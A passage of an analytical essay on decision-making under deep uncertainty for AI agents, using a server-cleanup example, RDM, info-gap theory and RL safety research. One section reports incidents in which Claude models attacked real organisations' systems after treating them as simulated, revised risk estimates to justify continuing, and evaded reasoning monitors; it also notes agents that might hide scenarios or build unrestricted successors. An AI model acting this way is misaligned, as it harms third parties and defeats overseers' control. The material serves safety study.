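A course exercise, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), rebuilds the model and shows how much confidence a bold plan can require. Evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The bold plan is the best one for a village that fully trusts this evidence. The cautious plan starts with very little pollution, increases it slowly and keeps a large safety margin. The bold plan is worth about 8 points more than the cautious one if the threshold is 0.9, but about 293 points less if it is 0.3. The village should therefore choose the bold plan only if the odds in favour of its evidence are better than about 37 to 1 (a *z* above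 97%).

That figure shouldn't count as Lempert and Collins's result. The exercise's author read the cautious plan's settings off a graph, compared only two of their seven plans, used two specific thresholds instead of full distributions, and could not fully reproduce their model.

Its equations help explain why a wrong estimate can do so much damage. A fifth of the lake's phosphorus remains from one year to the next, and nature adds 0.1 on average. The bold plan adds 0.31 in its first year, raising the concentration from 0.125 to about 0.435. If the threshold is 0.3, the lake turns cloudy before the villagers can learn from their mistake. A cloudy lake then recycles another 0.25 each year. Even if all the pollution stops, the concentration settles at about (0.25 + 0.1)/0.8, or 0.44, which is still above 0.3, so the lake stays cloudy. It would clear if the threshold were 0.9. The damage is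 therefore irreversible if the true threshold is far below the estimate. The villagers also get precise information about the threshold only when the lake is close to it.

The agent on the server could use the same score. Suppose it compares its estimate with one bad case in which *u* is 5, an error of 4. Deleting has a regret of 0 if the estimate is right and 15 in the bad case. Archiving has regrets of 2 and 1, and asking has regrets of 5 and 0.

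| Bad case | Asks if *z* is below | Deletes if *z* is above |
|---|---|---|
| An error of 4 | 25% | 87.5% |
| An error of 10 | 70% | 95% |

Between these limits, the agent archives the directory. Under the horizon rule with a horizon of 4, it would always ask, because that rule doesn't count the 3 points that asking loses if the estimate is right. Under the confidence rule with an error of 4 as the bad case, it asks only if it thinks its estimate is probably wrong.

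However, when every action faces the same bad case, *z* is an ordinary probability and the agent maximises expected utility over two possibilities. So the agent still needs one probability, and someone must specify how bad the bad case is. Changing the error from 4 to 10 moves the limit for asking from 25% to 70%. A designer should therefore use a horizon if past errors show how far estimates tend to miss, and confidence if they show how often estimates fail badly.

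### When novelty and danger come apart

Both rules rely on unfamiliarity as a warning sign, and it can mislead in either direction.

Suppose a company creates a hundred test machines with an unusual naming scheme and nothing important on them. The agent has never seen anything like them, so its novelty score is 0.9 and it asks about every directory. It gives up 5 points each time, or 500 in total. People who get a hundred pointless questions may also start to approve requests without reading them, which would make asking less useful when something important is at risk.

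The payoffs should reflect that mistakes on these machines do little harm. The novelty score should stay as it is, because the machines really are unfamiliar. If a working backup can restore anything the agent deletes, each unit of error might subtract half a point instead of 5. Deleting then guarantees 10 − 0.5*h*, which is better than archiving at every horizon and better than asking up to a horizon of 10. The agent does have to check that the backup works, because it doesn't know this on an unfamiliar machine.

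The opposite case, in which a changed situation looks familiar, is more dangerous. The agent has cleaned the same server every month for a year, but last week another team started storing its only copy of some records in the directory the agent usually deletes. The novelty score and the horizon are both close to 0, so the agent deletes the directory. The village by the lake could make a similar mistake, because its confidence comes from nearby lakes that may resemble its own in every respect except the threshold.

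Setting a minimum of 1 for the horizon *h* would help, because the agent would then archive the directory even on a server it knows well. Archiving scores 2 points less than deleting when the estimate is right, but 14 points more when something has changed and the error is 4. The minimum therefore raises the average score if such changes affect more than one task in eight, or more than one in twenty if the error is 10. An operator who thinks changes are rarer than that could apply the minimum only to actions that nobody can undo, or have the agent check before each deletion when the files were last opened.

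### When waiting is dangerous

An agent can't always be safe by doing less, because some problems get worse while it waits. So far, asking the owner has always been worth 5 points, which leaves out any harm caused by the delay.

Climate policy has an established principle for this situation. The 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the IPCC (2007) discusses, calls for precautionary measures against serious or irreversible damage and states that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone them. A cautious agent might instead treat uncertainty as a reason to stop.

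Suppose the server's disk is filling up, and the server will stop if the disk fills before the owner replies. The agent estimates that it has plenty of time, but it doesn't know this server well. If delay could lower the value of asking by 4 points per unit of error, asking guarantees only 5 − 4*h*. Archiving then has a better guarantee than asking at every horizon, so the agent never waits for an answer, however unfamiliar the server is. It deletes the directory below a horizon of 0.5 and archives it above that. It can still message the owner while it archives the files, which keeps more options open than either action alone.

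The horizon rule therefore works when delay is dangerous, provided the table includes waiting as an action with its own uncertain payoff. A designer who hard-codes "when in doubt, stop and ask" has assumed that delay is harmless. The climate principle doesn't help the agent choose between two kinds of irreversible damage. Deleting the directory to stop the disk filling up is also a precautionary measure, and it could destroy the records.

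### When every option is bad

Now suppose the archive is offline and nobody can reach the owner. The agent can delete the directory, with a guarantee of 10 − 5*h*, or do nothing and let the server stop, with a guarantee of −10 − 2*h*. The novelty score gives a horizon of 10. Deleting guarantees −40 and doing nothing guarantees −30, so the agent does nothing under the horizon rule.

Info-gap theory with a requirement of 0 leads to the opposite choice. Deleting meets this requirement up to a horizon of 2, and doing nothing never meets it, so the agent deletes the directory. This makes sense if all negative results are equally unacceptable, because deleting at least has a chance of avoiding one. If −40 is much worse than −30, the agent should do nothing. The agent can't tell from a novelty score which of these is true.

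An operator could set a floor on the guaranteed payoff and tell the agent what to do if no action reaches it. For example, the agent might compress some log files to gain an hour and call an engineer on duty. But if the instruction is just "stop", the agent lets the server fail, which is one of the bad options. So the fallback needs to be assigned a payoff like any other action, and somebody needs to check in advance that it will be available when the usual options are not.

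### Who would set the numbers

Hardly any of these quantities come from the situation itself. Some require technical evidence and others authority over what the agent may put at risk, so one person is unlikely to be the right source for all of them.

| Quantity | What it requires | Who could set it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of *u* | Inspection of the server | The agent |
| Payoffs | A judgement about harm and delay | The operator, with the owners of the files |
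| Novelty score | A comparison with past tasks | The developer |
| Conversion from score to horizon, or to confidence | Records of past errors at different scores | The developer, with checks by the operator |
| Envelope | Knowledge of which parts of the system are unfamiliar | The agent, within limits from the developer |
| Minimum horizon | Records of unnoticed changes | The operator |
| Floor and fallback | Authority to accept a bad outcome | The operator |

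People often adjust such numbers after seeing their consequences, as ENGS 199.20 notes about limits on acceptable regret. An operator can do this safely between tasks, for example by checking which server actions each conversion formula would have produced in the past month. An agent that could lower its own horizon during a task could remove the restriction whenever it got in the way. It seems safer to let the agent raise its horizon but not lower it below the value that follows from its score.

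The agent's estimate and envelope are harder to supervise, because the agent has to produce them on the spot. A larger horizon also widens the ranges of only the quantities the agent has thought to include, so even a horizon of 100 around *u* does not cover a possibility that never occurred to it.

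## Scenarios an agent writes for itself, and those it misses

An agent can look for possibilities it has overlooked by searching for ways its own plans could fail, as RDM's analysts do. A language model can describe futures in words instead of simulating them. This is fast and needs no equations, but the model may leave out important futures or wrongly predict what would happen in them.

### From a first plan to a better one

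The procedure takes time, so an agent should save it for consequential actions, especially those that nobody can undo.

| Step | What the agent does | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| **State the plan** | Writes down the action and what it expects to happen | Delete the directory, which frees space and bothers nobody |
| **List load-bearing assumptions** | Asks which beliefs would make the plan fail if they were false | Nothing will read the files again, anything valuable exists elsewhere, the operator has authority over the directory |
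| **Write scenarios** | Describes several ways in which each assumption could be false | A monthly job reads the files, they are the only copy of some records, they belong to another team |
| **Test every action** | Predicts what each action, including waiting, would do in each scenario | Deleting loses the records, archiving interrupts the monthly job |
| **Search for counterexamples** | Looks for scenarios in which the leading plan does badly | What could go wrong after archiving? |
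| **Revise the plan** | Changes the plan and tests it again | Archive, watch the next monthly job, then delete |
| **Fix signposts** | Decides in advance what to do after each observation | If the job fails, restore the files |

The revised plan, which was not among the agent's original three actions, comes from looking at where archiving loses points. The archive stores leftovers forever, and somebody has to restore the files if the monthly job needs them. An agent that watches the job can restore the files within minutes if they are needed, or delete the archived copy if the job runs without them.

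| | Leftovers | Monthly job reads them | Only copy of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Archive** | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| **Archive, watch, delete** | 9 | 4 | −100 |
| **Archive, watch, delete only what exists elsewhere** | 8 or 9 | 4 | 6 |

The plan in the second row is better than archiving in two states, but another search for counterexamples reveals a serious flaw. No monthly job reads the records, so the job runs normally and the agent deletes the only copy. The agent can fix this by deleting only files it has also found elsewhere. Leftovers with no second copy then stay in the archive, an outcome still worth 8.

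The new plan now dominates archiving alone, and the largest regret falls from 3 to at most 2. The choice of decision rule still matters, however. An agent using maximin would still ask the owner, because asking is worth 5 in every state and the new plan is worth only 4 if a monthly job reads the files.

The agent also needs to choose its signposts carefully. If the job fails, the agent should restore the files and tell the operator, and if it succeeds, the agent can start looking for second copies. But if somebody has paused the job for a holiday, nothing will happen, and the agent could mistake this for success. It should therefore check the job's log instead of waiting for complaints.

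The scenarios also have to differ in ways that matter. If every scenario in which somebody needs the files involves a monthly job, watching the files for one month seems sufficient, but a yearly job or an auditor could still need them later. An operator could tell the agent to vary who needs the files, when and why. The agent should use its list to find flaws rather than count successes, because splitting one scenario into several can change the number of successes.

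### Working without analysts or a simulator

RAND tested the water plan with a program whose equations stayed the same in every run and were open to inspection. An agent on an unfamiliar server has no such program, so it has to predict for itself what will break.

*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) discusses planning methods in which a language model both chooses actions and predicts their results. Most of these methods don't account for one action having several possible results. Several did much worse in a block-stacking task when each action had a 20% chance of failing than when actions always worked.

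An earlier method called RAP asks the model several times what an action would lead to, then plans from the most frequent answer. This could hide the failures that a cautious agent needs to find. If the model predicts nine times that deleting a directory is harmless and once that it destroys records, the planner continues as if it were harmless. An agent following RDM should instead find out which assumption led the model to predict that records would be destroyed.

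DeLLMa, another method that Deng and colleagues describe, comes closer to this. It uses a language model to identify hidden factors and forecast how likely their possible outcomes are, though an agent in unfamiliar surroundings may have little basis for the forecasts. PlanU itself tracks the whole spread of results, but it learns by trying actions in the real environment and rewards the planner for exploring unfamiliar states. An agent deciding whether to delete the only copy of some records can't learn this way, because it can delete them only once. It can, however, run easy tests that change little or nothing, such as checking when somebody last opened the files.

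An agent also has limited time to write scenarios. If 5% of the scenarios a model tends to write would expose a certain flaw, an agent that writes 30 independent scenarios has about a 21% chance of missing the flaw, and one that writes 90 has about a 1% chance. But scenarios that one model writes in a single session are not independent, because each may build on the ones before it. And if the model never thinks of anything that would expose the flaw, writing more scenarios won't help. The agent would probably do better to question each assumption separately than to write a long list of scenarios.

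An agent working alone has no stakeholders present to say what counts as a failure, so it could settle on a standard that its preferred plan happens to meet. The operator should therefore set the standard in advance and remember that the owner of the records may want a stricter one.

The remaining difficulty is that the same model writes the scenarios and judges whether they apply. This arrangement has failed badly in a series of real incidents.

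### When Claude treated the internet as a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic and an outside partner were testing the models' hacking abilities in fictional exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. When the models came across real systems, they treated them as part of the exercise.

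Anthropic found the incidents in July 2026 by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It described them at the time as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that the models had left the simulation. Anthropic also thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were part of the exercise.

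Without internet access, the models could not have harmed anybody outside the exercise. The assumption that they had no access was false, so their actions were attacks on real organisations.

The models did consider that the internet could be real, so this was not a case of unawareness. Anthropic reported this in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after a longer investigation that also uncovered a fourth incident. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

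The models in the three original incidents responded differently to this evidence:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real, then decided that it was simulated.
- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it later realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

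Mythos 5 had therefore already written the scenario that mattered. A longer list would not have helped, because the model dismissed the relevant item.

Anthropic's investigators took each result Mythos 5 had received from its software tools and showed it, without the surrounding history, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of cases, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and not addressed the question in 27%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the separate instances had to say whether the results were real, while Mythos 5 had mostly not been asked. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an agent in the middle of a task is a poor judge of its own assumptions.

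The model's answers also changed as the task went on. The investigators paused the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers soon after it committed to its harmful plan, but in about 15% some 180 actions later. An agent should therefore write its scenarios before it starts, and a fresh instance should check them later.

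The fresh instance should see the evidence, not just the agent's explanation of it. Anthropic tested monitoring systems that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Judging the evidence correctly may not be enough to stop an agent. The investigators added signs that the internet was real to the record, just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. In about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, the model then wrote that its target might be real, but it went outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45%. Only an outright statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminding the model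 which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

These results support fixing signposts in advance, but also suggest that the agent shouldn't be responsible for acting on them. An ordinary program could block connections to any system the operator has not approved. On the server, a program could block deletion of the archived files until the log records a successful run of the monthly job.

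The investigators also asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. An agent that revises a probability after seeing which action it supports can make an expected-utility calculation favour almost any choice.

Comparing the consequences directly would be safer. Stopping in a simulated environment leaves an exercise unfinished, while continuing in a real one means attacking somebody who never agreed to take part. Even if there is only a 5% chance that the environment is real, stopping is better if the attack would do more than 19 times as much harm as finishing the exercise would do good.

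### Possibilities that nobody listed

Separate judges and automatic signposts help only with possibilities that somebody has thought of. The list of scenarios is especially likely to be incomplete in unfamiliar situations, so the procedure is least reliable there, even though that is where the agent most needs it.

RDM's developers accept that no one can list every relevant factor in advance. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that running many simulations and repeatedly looking for new strategies reduces unawareness but does not eliminate it. They mention that robust satisficing might be defended on the grounds that actions with acceptable results in the known scenarios may also be more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones. They find no clear evidence that RDM's developers rely on this argument, and are not sure that they endorse it themselves.

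An engineer's safety margin can protect against causes of failure that the engineer didn't foresee. A beam with enough spare strength will hold extra weight whether it comes from snow, stored bricks or something else, because the effect on the beam is the same. But spare strength offers little protection if the ground under the supports gives way.

Archiving similarly lets the files be restored whatever the reason somebody wants them back, including reasons the agent never imagined, such as a lawsuit or a request from a returning employee. But if the files are medical records that the law forbids anyone to move off the server, moving them does harm that restoring them doesn't undo. The three original states didn't include this harm, because in each of them any harm came from the files being missing. Robustness to listed scenarios therefore protects against new causes of a familiar kind of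 harm, but not necessarily against other kinds.

A plan can also fail if the agent fits it too closely to its list of scenarios. Watching one monthly job deals with that job but misses a yearly one. Requiring a second copy of the files is a more general precaution, because somebody can still recover them when the yearly job runs. To test how general a plan is, the agent could have a separate instance write more scenarios and keep them hidden until the plan is finished.

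Two independent lists can also give a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one instance writes 12 scenarios and another writes 10, with 8 in common. The first list contains 80% of the second, so if it also contains 80% of all relevant scenarios, there are about 15 in total. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing. If they had only 3 scenarios in common, the estimate would be 40 in total, with 21 missing. Two instances of the same model probably overlook many of the same scenarios, which makes the estimate too low, so a large estimated gap is a useful warning but a small one is only weak evidence that the lists are nearly complete.

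### Planning for a surprise without knowing what it is

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, consider how people can act sensibly when they know their list of possibilities is incomplete. They cannot name the possibilities they have missed, but they can learn from experience that there usually are some. An agent could learn this from its log. If something it had not listed turned out to matter on several new servers, it should expect that its list for the next one will also leave out something that matters.

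Grant and Quiggin use this idea to defend the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle applies when no surprise can affect the results of one of the options, and it rules out every plan open to bad surprises. They think this is often too cautious. It would forbid even a study of whether a project is dangerous, because if the study found a danger and the project were cancelled, the money spent on the study would be lost.

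Their modified principle allows a plan that is open to bad surprises if it has a fallback that limits the loss. This rules out deleting the directory immediately but may allow the agent to archive it first. Let *V* be the plan's expected advantage over the secure option if there is no surprise, *c* the cost of adding the fallback, and *d* the most that the plan could then lose, compared with the secure option, if there is a bad surprise. The fallback is good enough if

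*V* − *c* > *d*.

If the probability of a bad surprise is *p*, the average gain over the secure option is at least

(1 − *p*)(*V* − *c*) − *pd*.

When the first condition holds, this gain is positive for any *p* below one half, so the agent only needs to know that a bad surprise is less likely than not.

In the server example, suppose asking is the secure option and the agent expects the files to be leftovers. If they are, deleting them is worth 5 points more than asking, so *V* is 5. Archiving them and watching the job before deletion reduces that gain by 1 point, so *c* is 1 and the plan is 4 points better than asking. If a surprise could make the plan at most 2 points worse than asking, the fallback is good enough, since 4 is more than 2. The plan is better than asking on average as long as the probability of a bad surprise is below two thirds.

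Each part of this argument can fail in unfamiliar surroundings. Asking is not secure if the disk may fill up before the owner replies, and Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that without a secure option their principle may rule out everything. On a completely unfamiliar server, a bad surprise may also be more likely than not. In that case, Grant and Quiggin would allow a return to the strong form, under which the agent should ask.

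The limit on losses, *d*, is the hardest part to justify. In Grant and Quiggin's main example, the study reveals any serious hazard before the decision-maker approves the project, so the largest loss from a surprise is the price of the study. The agent has no such guarantee about the archive. If the law forbids moving the files, the loss could be far more than 2 points, and the agent would have overlooked a danger in the fallback itself. Before it moves anything, it should take precautions that change as little as possible, such as reading logs.

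An agent may also see no reason to take these precautions. If it considers only the possibilities it has listed, a rule that forbids some plans can never raise its expected payoff and may lower it. The rule makes sense only to someone who takes the unlisted possibilities seriously.

Grant and Quiggin describe a related problem in which a company proposes a project and a regulator decides whether to approve it. The company receives the benefits, while other people suffer any damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the company has no reason to pay for a study, because the study could only lead to a rejection. The company may find a study worthwhile if the regulator rejects unstudied projects.

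An agent whose instructions reward it only for finishing tasks is in a similar position to the company, because every scenario it reports gives somebody another reason to stop it. An operator could forbid irreversible actions until the agent has listed scenarios and a separate instance has tried to add more. But the study in Grant and Quiggin's example always finds the hazard if there is one, while a language model's list might miss it. The operator could still let the agent archive the directory after checking that it may move the files, and decide later whether to delete them.

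## Experiments with artificial agents

Researchers have built or analysed several artificial agents that act more cautiously when they know less. Most of this work does not cite RDM or info-gap theory, but it tests parts of the approach described so far. Much of it belongs to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The tasks are far smaller than running a server or supplying a region with water, so researchers can measure how often caution helped and how much it hurt performance.

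### Learning when to ask for help

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) showed an agent pictures of handwritten digits and gave it eleven actions. Ten each named a digit and earned 1 point if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, asking for help, always earned 0.25. The agent knew the actions only by number, so it had to discover that one of them was safe. After training, it saw pictures of clothes or letters instead.

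The usual approach is to train one neural network to predict each action's reward, then take the action with the highest predicted reward. This works badly on a picture of a boot, because the agent won't choose the safe action if even one of the other ten predictions is too high. Such an agent asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures.

To produce a more cautious agent, the researchers trained 2,000 networks on the same digits, each with different random starting values and the examples in a different order. The networks make similar predictions for digits, and they all predict that the eleventh action earns 0.25, because it always did in training, but their predictions for the boot differ. The training procedure repeatedly draws *N* of the networks, finds the *k* that predict the lowest reward for the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions), and adjusts the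 policy to do better under those. If *k* equals *N*, this maximises the average prediction. If *k* is 1 and *N* is large, it is close to maximin.

Suppose three networks predict that calling the boot a 5 will earn rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0. An agent that relies on the average prediction, 0.5, calls the boot a 5. An agent that relies on the worst prediction asks for help, even though nobody has told it that boots are unusual or that asking is safe.

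The table shows how often the agents asked for help.

| | Digits | Clothes | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One network** | almost never | about 2% | about 1% |
| **1-of-20, all pictures together** | almost never | 29% | 6% |
| **1-of-20, one picture at a time** | 2% | 89% | 68% |

The two cautious agents define the worst case differently. In the middle row, the procedure looks for networks that are pessimistic on average over thousands of pictures. A network that is pessimistic about one boot may be optimistic about the next, so these differences partly cancel out. In the last row, the procedure looks for networks that are pessimistic about the single picture the agent has to deal with. An agent deciding whether to delete one directory also faces a single case, and should not discount the danger because its prospects are good elsewhere.

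This caution lowered the agents' scores very little on familiar pictures. All the agents labelled 96–99% of new digits correctly. An agent loses 0.75 points when it asks about a digit it would have got right, so asking 2% of the time lowers its average score by at most 0.015 points per digit. The researchers defined no rewards for the unfamiliar pictures and judged the agents' behaviour there by eye, so they did not measure how much caution helped or hurt on them.

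Other versions of the experiment made the safe choice harder to find. In one, every action had the same expected reward if the agent was guessing, but higher-numbered actions had larger gains and losses. The most cautious agents tended to choose lower numbers for pictures of clothes. In another, a signal in the input showed whether help was available, and asking for unavailable help was the worst possible action. The cautious agents often asked when help was available and never when it was not.

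Caution also depended on experience. When the researchers added some noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, the more robust agents were no more likely to ask for help. The networks had seen too few examples to learn that asking reliably earns a small reward. With 10% of the digits, the agents were cautious again, even more than with the full set. An agent therefore needs enough practice with a safe option in familiar situations to rely on it in unfamiliar ones.

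The last task was a simple driving game. The car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward and loses points for driving in the ditch or hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but afterwards they also appeared on the road. Agents that acted on the average prediction almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their networks had learned that collisions are bad anywhere, not just in a ditch. However, they also travelled a shorter distance.

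In all of these tasks, the agent knew exactly how its actions would change its situation and was uncertain only about the rewards. An agent that doesn't know whether deleting a directory will break a monthly job is uncertain about the effects of its actions, a problem Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave for future work.

### Handing over to a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its prospects look uncertain. The mentor, which can be a person or another program, has to know a safe action but does not have to recognise every dangerous one. The paper contains theorems but no experiments.

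The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that they could fall as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. Once it has become used to high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. Let *p* be the probability it gives to receiving −*L* at every step from now on. The most it can expect per step is then

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*L*) = 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*.

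The agent hands over when the reward it expects falls to −1, which must happen by the time *p*, the chance of disaster, reaches 2/(*L* + 1). If *L* is 999, a 0.2% chance is enough to make it hand over.

Novelty raises *p* because of how the agent forms its beliefs. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of these programs behave normally until a certain event and produce a reward of −*L* from then on. If the event has never happened, the agent has no evidence against them. An event with a simple description, such as the first deletion of a directory, needs only a short program, so the agent gives the possibility more weight. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore call a moment novel if a short program could read the agent's history and stop exactly there. Few moments in any one history can be highly novel in this sense, so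 the agent doesn't hand over all the time.

The agent in this method maximises expected reward, whereas the rule that converts a novelty score into a horizon uses maximin. The agent's caution comes from deliberately pessimistic beliefs, and the designer still has to choose how cautious it should be by setting *L*.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove two main results:

- **Performance.** The agent also follows a randomly chosen mentor from time to time, to learn what the mentors know. Over *T* steps, the number of steps at which it is clearly worse than its best mentor grows no faster than roughly *T*^(2/3), so the share of such steps shrinks towards zero.
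- **Safety.** Suppose the shortest program that can recognise some event is *K* bits long. If *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), where *C* is a constant, the agent never causes the event through its own choices until a mentor has caused it.

Unlike most methods discussed here, the safety result applies to events that nobody has listed. But each extra bit in an event's description doubles the required *L*, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe requires an *L* about a million times larger. The mentors must also be safe, because the result guarantees only that the agent won't be the first to do something such as delete a directory. If a mentor has already deleted one, the guarantee no longer helps.

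The performance result assumes that the real environment is among those the agent considers and that real rewards are never negative. It also allows the agent to spend a long time following mentors. The agent starts following a random mentor with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, and continues for ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, the agent still spends about 70% of its time following mentors around its millionth step, and about 26% around its billionth. These figures exclude the times it hands over control for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen chose this schedule to make the proof work, and a practical agent might need much less supervision.

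No computer can run the agent exactly as Ebtekar and Cohen define it, because it would have to consider every possible program. They hope that neural networks can approximate it, and say that experiments will have to show whether a good balance between performance and safety is possible.

They also acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. On the hundred harmless test machines with strange names, it might hand over to its mentor repeatedly. It could not be the first to achieve something easy to describe but beyond its mentor's abilities. It might also create a successor that lacks these restrictions and that the mentor might be unable to stop.

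### Replacing one prior with a set

A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a single probability distribution over the environments it might be in. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that can use a set of hypotheses instead. The agent averages over the hypotheses when it has good grounds for assigning them probabilities. Otherwise, it leaves them unweighted and judges each action by its lowest expected reward under any of them. When new evidence arrives, the agent keeps track of what its plan would have earned if the evidence had been different, so that its later choices remain consistent with the original plan.

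In four simple tests, this agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one when its set contained only one hypothesis. Aryal and colleagues then gave it two slot-machine arms. The chance of a reward was between 30% and 70% for one arm and between 40% and 80% for the other, and could change at every step for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a reward.

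The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm. That choice can lose up to 0.5 per pull compared with the better arm, while choosing the second arm loses at most 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen prior is dangerous, but not that the infra-Bayesian agent does better than every Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent also never learns in this setting. It ignores even a long run of rewards from the first arm, because an adversary could be using them to lure it.

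In the next, more informative test, one arm gives 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives points more often also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points. In a safe world, neither arm does. Each Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't use one. The table gives results for agents that always take the action with the highest value. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy for the true world, summed over the whole run.

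| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, it did much worse than the Bayesian agent. Its regret was 39.6, equivalent to choosing the wrong arm 99 times, since each wrong choice in a safe world loses 0.4 points on average. The Bayesian agent's regret was equivalent to one wrong choice.

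Aryal and colleagues did not test priors between 1% and 99%. Their figures are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm, in which case each of these pulls would lose about 9.6 points on average. An agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward should then avoid that arm if the chance of a risky world is above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4%. A Bayesian agent that started at 50% would therefore probably have been cautious too. It could also learn from a long enough run without a catastrophe that its world was probably safe. Using a set makes most sense when the designer has no confidence in any prior and can accept losing a lot of reward in safe worlds.

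It can also be difficult to compute what such an agent should do. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study learners that know only part of how their environment works, while an adversary chooses the rest. They compare the learner's reward with the best guarantee available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. In a special case with linear rewards and constraints, they prove a reasonably fast program can learn to do almost as well. But several small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A designer may therefore have to simplify how the agent represents its uncertainty so that it can act at all.

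### Planning several steps ahead

Many agents take a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The standard model for this is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It lists the possible states, actions and rewards, and gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains the robust version, which allows a set 𝒫 of plausible transition probabilities. If R(π, P) is the total discounted reward of policy π under the probabilities P, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

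max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ].

A designer can build the uncertainty set by letting each estimated probability be wrong by up to ε, with a larger ε for transitions the agent has rarely observed. This is similar to an info-gap model in which the horizon of uncertainty depends on novelty, with a separate envelope for each part of the environment.

Solving robust MDPs is NP-hard in general. Researchers usually make the problem tractable by assuming that the probabilities in each state can take their worst values independently of those in other states. This assumption can make an agent too pessimistic. For example, if two archives share a disk, the faults that disk causes in them are not independent.

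An agent can also be too cautious if its policy ignores what it will learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action always leads to a good state and the other always leads to a bad one, but the agent does not know which is which. Without a memory, it can do no better than choose at random every time. Because a mistake does no lasting damage, an agent with a memory can choose at random once, see what happens and choose correctly from then on. Over ten attempts, it reaches the good state 9.5 times on average, compared with 5 times for the agent without a memory.

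Several policies may do equally well in the worst case. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. Because the wind doesn't respond to the drone's policy, it makes sense to compare how equally robust policies do in milder wind. They call a policy *best-effort* if no other policy does at least as well under every plausible set of probabilities and better under at least one. They prove that, when uncertainty is independent between states, there is always a best-effort policy that is also optimal in the worst case.

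Suppose an agent is trying to reach a rewarding state. One action succeeds with probability *q* and another with probability 2*q*, where *q* may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, *q* is 0 and neither action can succeed, so a robust planner is indifferent between them. But the second action is twice as likely to succeed for every other value of *q*, so only a policy of always taking it is best-effort.

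To find such a policy, Abate and colleagues first compute the policies with the highest worst-case reward, then keep those among them with the highest best-case reward. If several remain, they compare how quickly each policy's reward changes as conditions move away from the worst and best cases.

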